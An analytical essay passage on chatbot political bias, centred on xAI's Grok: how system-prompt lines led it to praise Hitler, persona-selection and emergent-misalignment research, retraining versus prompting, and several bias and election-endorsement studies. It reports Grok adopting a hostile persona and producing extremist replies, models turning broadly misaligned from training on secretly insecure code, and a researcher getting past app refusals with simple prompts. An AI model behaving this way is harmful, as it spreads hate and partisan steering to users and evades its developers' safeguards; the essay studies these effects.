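*The Persona Selection Model*, by three Anthropic researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), connects the two explanations. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. We can then predict the effect of training on an example by asking what sort of character would give that answer. Someone who secretly puts security flaws in code is probably malicious in other ways too. But if the user asked for insecure code, writing it is just being helpful, and training on that version of the examples doesn't cause broad misalignment.

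xAI's lines suggest a person on X who is proud of offending people, joins in an angry thread and matches its tone, which is not much like a careful assistant. The request to reply "just like a human" may have made Grok even less like one. Marks and colleagues cite research that found an internal direction for how much a model is acting as an assistant. Pushing models away from the assistant end seemed to make them "forget" that they were AI assistants, and some kinds of conversation had a similar but milder effect. Other work they cite found that system prompts and training can both move a model along the same internal directions for traits such as "evil".

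Two later papers support this account. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the assistant as a patchwork of many speakers whose values it inherits. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), assistants trained only on stories about human characters who resembled them took on traits from those characters. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They also warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than those created by post-training, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

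### What each explanation predicts

Copying and bundling lead to different predictions for the same prompt:

| Test | If Grok copied its users | If the prompt moved a bundle of traits |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions with no thread | Ordinary answers | Extreme answers on some subjects |
| A hostile left-wing thread | Hostile left-wing replies | Hostile right-wing replies |
| Tone-matching line removed, line about offending people kept | Extreme replies stop | Extreme replies continue |

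xAI could have run all of these tests, but it has published no results for any of them. What is public points both ways. The company blamed the tone-matching line in particular, which favours copying. Engadget reports that Grok produced some Nazi references without anyone prompting it, which favours bundling, though a screenshot of a reply may leave out the thread above it. Grok also didn't echo the troll account, whose post attacked the dead children from a supposedly left-wing position. It took the side of the people who were angry at the account.

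Most likely, the hostile threads and the instruction to match them moved Grok towards a certain kind of character, and it wrote what it had learned in training to associate with such a character.

### What the episode implies about resistance

This episode counts most against the view that Grok has stable values. If firm values had kept its answers on abortion in place, they should also have kept it from praising Hitler, which almost everyone rejects. Yet a few lines of text and some hostile users were enough to make it do so. Nobody has published what fraction of Grok's replies that day were extreme, and people shared the worst ones, so Grok may have behaved normally in most conversations. Even so, a firm value should have prevented these replies in almost any conversation.

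The tests by Alali and colleagues used no system prompts, so Grok-3-mini's persistence in them doesn't support this view. A model might well hold its position in an argument but give it up when the prompt describes a different kind of speaker. Defenders of stable values could reply that the values belong to the Assistant character and that xAI's lines replaced that character, but that wouldn't explain why the company's other prompts failed.

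Most writing about Hitler condemns him, so the training-data view holds only if the model learns many voices from its training text and the prompt selects one. The Grok episode gives this version some support, because the training text would also explain why certain traits go together.

The prompt on 8 July was strong but imprecise, which counts against the view that system prompts are weak. The log-odds formula suggests why an owner could easily overshoot with such a prompt. With the made-up numbers above, a hostile thread with none of the three lines gives a 0.2% chance of praise for Hitler. One line raises it to 1.5%, two lines to 10% and three to 45%. Each line adds the same amount of evidence, but the first line's effect would hardly show up in a small test, and someone who concluded that it had done nothing might reasonably add another.

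## Whether retraining moves what prompts did not

Adding or removing prompt lines doesn't change how a model answers without a system prompt, but retraining can. If new data or rewards shift those answers, then the model had learned its political leaning and could learn to drop it, and editing prompts was the wrong method for xAI to use.

If retraining moved a model to the right, that would count against the idea that a capable model ends up on the left whatever its developer does. If the model also stayed accurate, the result would count against Krugman's claim that a chatbot can move right only by believing conspiracy theories. Weaker versions of the stable-values view would survive, because training can presumably replace values that training created. A partial shift might be more informative, since the answers that survived retraining would be the most likely to reflect something firmer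 than habit.

Bućan and colleagues argue that whoever writes the prompt can change a model's default position, but that if no prompt can reach a position, the limit is in the model, and only retraining or direct changes to its activations can correct it. Grok 4.3 readily took conservative positions when a persona described them. xAI's trouble therefore looks a little odd, because Musk was complaining about the default, which should have been easier to change. But he wanted Grok to give different answers as itself, on every subject, and that is hard to write down as a prompt.

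### New data and new rewards

In June 2025, Musk proposed using Grok 3.5 to rewrite the training corpus because it would have "advanced reasoning". The Decoder reports that he considered calling this model Grok 4. The plan is somewhat circular because Grok 3.5 would itself have been trained on the uncorrected text. It would presumably delete whatever it classified as wrong, including any "divisive fact" it classified that way. xAI could instruct it to favour certain claims, but the correction would then depend on a prompt again. The one clear advantage is that staff could check samples of the rewritten text before training on it, whereas they can't check live replies on X before they are posted.

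Snoswell points out in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used the facts that X users sent in. Musk had also said that xAI removes text written by language models from its training data to maintain quality, which is hard to reconcile with training on a corpus that a language model has rewritten.

A developer can also change the balance of the training text without rewriting any of it. Snoswell writes that OpenAI considered Wikipedia a high-quality source and showed it to GPT-3 up to six times more than other datasets. In the pretraining data that Ceron and colleagues sampled, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by roughly two to one, so showing the right-leaning ones twice would make the counts about equal. The model might still not be politically balanced, because the instruction-tuning examples they examined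 were far more lopsided.

xAI was working on the rewards as well. According to a Business Insider investigation that Snoswell cites, the company instructed its human raters, whom it calls "AI tutors", to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It told new tutors that Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias". But it also told them that Grok should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. A tutor therefore had to decide which debates have only one reasonable side, and much of the politics is in that decision.

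A warning about woke ideology would be about as vague in a system prompt as xAI's line on media bias. It becomes more specific in training, because tutors apply it to particular answers and the model learns from their ratings. Those rated answers are closer to the worked examples that shifted models so much in the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues. But when tutors disagree about what counts as woke, their ratings partly cancel out, so the model probably learns most from the clearest cases.

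Users may also influence the training. xAI's privacy policy, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, allows the company to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to develop Grok. According to the report, xAI doesn't directly explain what role this data plays in training. If it plays a large role, the politics of the users who rate answers could shift Grok's default political leanings without anyone at xAI intending it.

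This makes it hard to attribute any particular change in Grok to retraining. According to The American Prospect (2025), experts agreed in July 2025 that Musk was almost certainly using fine-tuning, changes to the system prompt, or both. The Decoder reports that from April 2025 both Grok 2 and Grok 3 avoided a direct answer when users asked who spreads the most disinformation on X. The two models have different weights, so a shared instruction is a more likely cause than two rounds of retraining. But the fix to the underlying model that xAI promised that July presumably meant retraining.

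### Grok's default in May 2026

In the study by Bućan and colleagues, Grok 4.3 was the only model that started right of centre on economics, scoring 45.8 against a midpoint of 50. It scored 59.1 on the society axis, which put it on the progressive side with the other six models.

Rozado in 2023, and The New York Times in 2025, testing Grok without xAI's editorial instructions, found Grok much closer to its rivals. By May 2026, Grok differed from the others on economics with no political prompt. Retraining is the most obvious explanation, but the evidence is fairly thin. The three tests used different questions, and Grok was only 4.2 points from the centre, a small distance compared with the shifts that personas produced. Bućan and colleagues put little weight on the exact coordinates.

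Grok's economic and social answers had already diverged under xAI's prompt of 11 July 2025. Ten months later, a similar split appeared without that prompt. Perhaps the July prompt brought out a split that was already in the weights, or perhaps xAI's training has had more success with economics. Either way, the wording of the July prompt can't fully explain the split.

### The Washington Post test

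*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a June 2026 Washington Post test of six models. The Post took its questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study and asked for answers of no more than 30 words. A reporter then judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one, or both. The table combines the scores in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* with the model versions in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

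| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Schaul writes that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still took a wholly left-leaning position more often. That is true, but the margin is small. With 30 questions, the percentages correspond to 12 left-only answers, 10 right-only answers and eight with both sides. Tossing a fair coin for each of the 22 one-sided answers would produce a split at least that uneven 83% of the time.

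Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced models, which is misleading in a different way. Gemini nearly always presented both sides, but Grok took one side on almost three quarters of the questions and looked balanced overall because its choices happened to cancel out. A user who asked Grok a single question would usually have got a one-sided answer.

One of Grok's right-only answers was on trans rights, and it matched Musk's position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone intervened on certain topics, and suggests that Grok leans left elsewhere because it learned from the same data as other chatbots, or from their outputs. In December 2023 Grok had told a user that trans women are real women, so its answer on this social issue does seem to have moved from left to right. The Post used its own system prompt, which suggests that the change is in the weights. But a model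 that answers a third of questions from the right will agree with Musk on some of them anyway, so one match is weak evidence that anyone targeted trans rights.

The test's results also depended heavily on its instructions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay that reran part of the test, found that GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell from 80% to 62% without the word limit and to 34% with no system prompt. The share fell to about 16% when the essay also dropped questions on which few Republicans hold the supposedly right-wing view, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Under a stricter scoring method, about 73% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions still showed some preference for the left.

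The author did not rerun Grok. Given more space, Grok would probably present both sides more often, but nobody knows whether the number of left-only or right-only answers would fall faster. The gap is two questions, so a difference there could easily reverse the result.

Arya's score is surprising because Gab, a right-wing social media company, says it built the model with "conservative principles". Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* describes Gab's chatbot as one of several that conservative companies created to counter the liberal bias of mainstream chatbots. If Gab relies mainly on a system prompt, the Post may have tested Arya without the text that makes it conservative. The score would then be weak evidence that even a determined owner can't retrain a model to the right.

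A Forum AI study from the month before, covering more than 3,100 questions about the news, found a clearer lean to the right in Grok. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left. Grok also made a factual error in nearly 52% of its answers about elections, compared with about 36% for the four chatbots together. Krugman might see the higher error rate as a consequence of moving a chatbot to the right, but the figures don't link the errors to the slant, and poor sources could have caused both.

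### The election test of October 2026

In *Ask a Model to Take a Side*, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in the year's races for Congress and governor. The prompt told the models to give one name and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's coverage, 92% of Grok's picks were Republicans and 97% of GPT's were Democrats. The models agreed in less than 10% of races.

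Those percentages exclude refusals. In the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？*, 林 (2026) recalculated them from Convovo's published data. In the study, the question was asked three times for each of 479 races, with web search switched on.

| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Named the Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Named the Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Refused | 375 | 313 |
| Other | 24 | 13 |
| Total answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |

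Grok therefore named a Republican in 66% of all its answers, and GPT named a Democrat in 75%. The 92% is a share of only the answers that chose between the two parties, although the headline of IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) presents it as a share of races.

GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 races in heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 races in heavily Democratic ones, so neither model was just backing the local favourite. Parikh noticed one exception for Grok, which was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican faced a scandal, such as claims of sexual harassment.

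The 92% and the near-even split in the Post's test came from different tasks as well as different versions of Grok, so the gap between them does not establish that xAI moved the model a long way in the four months from Grok 4.3 to 4.7. Choosing a candidate combines many issues into one decision, which can turn a moderate lean into a lopsided result. Suppose a model compares two candidates on nine issues and has a 70% chance of preferring the Republican on each. If it backs whoever wins more issues, it will choose the Republican about 90% of the time. Real issues are not independent, but the example shows that a model can reach 92% without being extreme.

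### Search, refusals and hidden text

Grok's choice of sources could also explain much of its preference for Republicans. It often used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia, but its results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X in 41%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT was more likely to look up health care and abortion and sometimes ignored the Republican candidate.

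Parikh later switched off search for a sample of 30 races. Given the candidates' names, GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them. Grok refused to choose in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", whereas for Grok "it really is the search pattern".

The conclusion about GPT seems sound, but the one about Grok goes further than the test allows, because a refusal conceals a preference and doesn't show that none exists. Convovo then repeated the test on all 479 races, and Grok refused all three times in 441 of them, compared with 43 for GPT. As 林 notes, those questions also gave the candidates' names and parties, unlike the original ones, so two things changed at once. Listing a Democrat and a Republican may make a question look more like a request for a political endorsement, which may be why Grok refused.

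The effects of search and weights are also harder to separate than Parikh's contrast suggests. Convovo's question didn't mention immigration or crime, so something led Grok to search for them. Parikh suspects that both models were looking for reasons to justify leanings they already had. To test this, an experimenter could give each model the other's search results. If Grok still recommended Republicans after reading what GPT had found, the preference would come from the model rather than the search results. If it switched to Democrats, its original recommendation would have depended on its choice of searches, which training could also have shaped.

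The most serious complication is that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens of input that the researchers hadn't written and could neither read nor remove. Parikh called this text potentially "hidden instructions". It may be harmless, such as a description of the search tool. But if it includes instructions about which sources to prefer or what to look up, the 92% would be a success for prompting, even though the study seems to show the effect of retraining. The same doubt applies to the May and June tests, which also used the API, since earlier versions of Grok may have received similar text.

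OpenAI objected that the API doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and the consumer apps of both companies did refuse to answer the question. Parikh got around the refusals with simple prompts and received recommendations that largely matched his earlier results. OpenAI's objection matters for understanding how the apps influence voters, but it matters less for locating the leaning, because a refusal in the app may only mean that the company has covered the leaning up.

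A year earlier, Grok had given at least one conservative user the opposite impression. In PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025), a writer for that right-wing site reports that Grok recommended voting Democrat when shown pictures of ballots and asked how to fill them in. This is an anecdote from someone with a point to make, and advising on a ballot is a different task from answering Convovo's question. It is consistent with Grok having moved right over the following year, but it doesn't show how.

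### Experiments that change only the training

xAI changes its data, rewards, prompts and search tools together, so Grok's record can't isolate the effect of any of them. Controlled experiments can, although most have used small or old models. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on modest amounts of left-leaning or right-leaning text, and its scores on political tests moved to the intended side. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and test scores are the easiest thing to move, but the result did establish that a left-leaning default is not an unavoidable property of a language model.

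A retrained leaning can shift conversations as an original one does, since the simulated partisans of Taubenfeld and colleagues drifted towards their model's new default. If that holds for larger models, a retrained chatbot would drift towards the leaning its owner wants, rather than away from it as happens when the owner changes only the prompt.

Retraining doesn't work equally well on every subject, though. Kabir and colleagues found it less effective on stances that had stayed stable under argument. Those stances may just need more training than others, but the researchers did not establish how much would be enough.

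### Whether training on some answers changes the rest

No company can train a model on every political question, so much depends on whether a correction spreads to questions the raters never saw. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's attempts to train its model Claude to behave ethically, which is a different aim from changing its politics. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, which reduced the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

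xAI's method, as far as outsiders know it, looks more like training on the test. A tutor who marks down a "woke" answer about gender corrects an answer about gender. The closest political equivalent of Anthropic's more successful method would be to train Grok on the reasoning behind conservative positions, so that it could apply the reasoning to new questions. Nobody has published such a comparison for political opinions.

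Even Anthropic is not very confident about its methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If ratings at xAI have similarly narrow effects, we would expect Grok to give conservative answers on the subjects that tutors corrected and its old answers elsewhere. Its results in the Post's test look rather like that, with 10 answers from the right and 12 from the left.

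The effects of training can also spread much too far, as they did in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues would explain the difference by the kind of character the examples imply. An answer that there are two genders could come from a conservative, but also from a biology textbook or a chatbot whose owner insists on that one point. The model's answers on abortion would be likely to change as well only if it learned to imitate the conservative.

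The essay on the Post's test suggests another reason social answers might be hard to move. Developers train their models intensively to avoid bigotry, and in text from the internet the most recognisable bigotry often appears alongside ordinary conservative opinion. A model may therefore learn to avoid both. This is the author's untested hunch. If it is right, a company that rewards conservative answers about race or gender also weakens some of the training that keeps its chatbot from writing hate speech. Rewarding conservative answers about taxes would be much less risky, which would help to explain why Grok's default crossed the centre on economics first.
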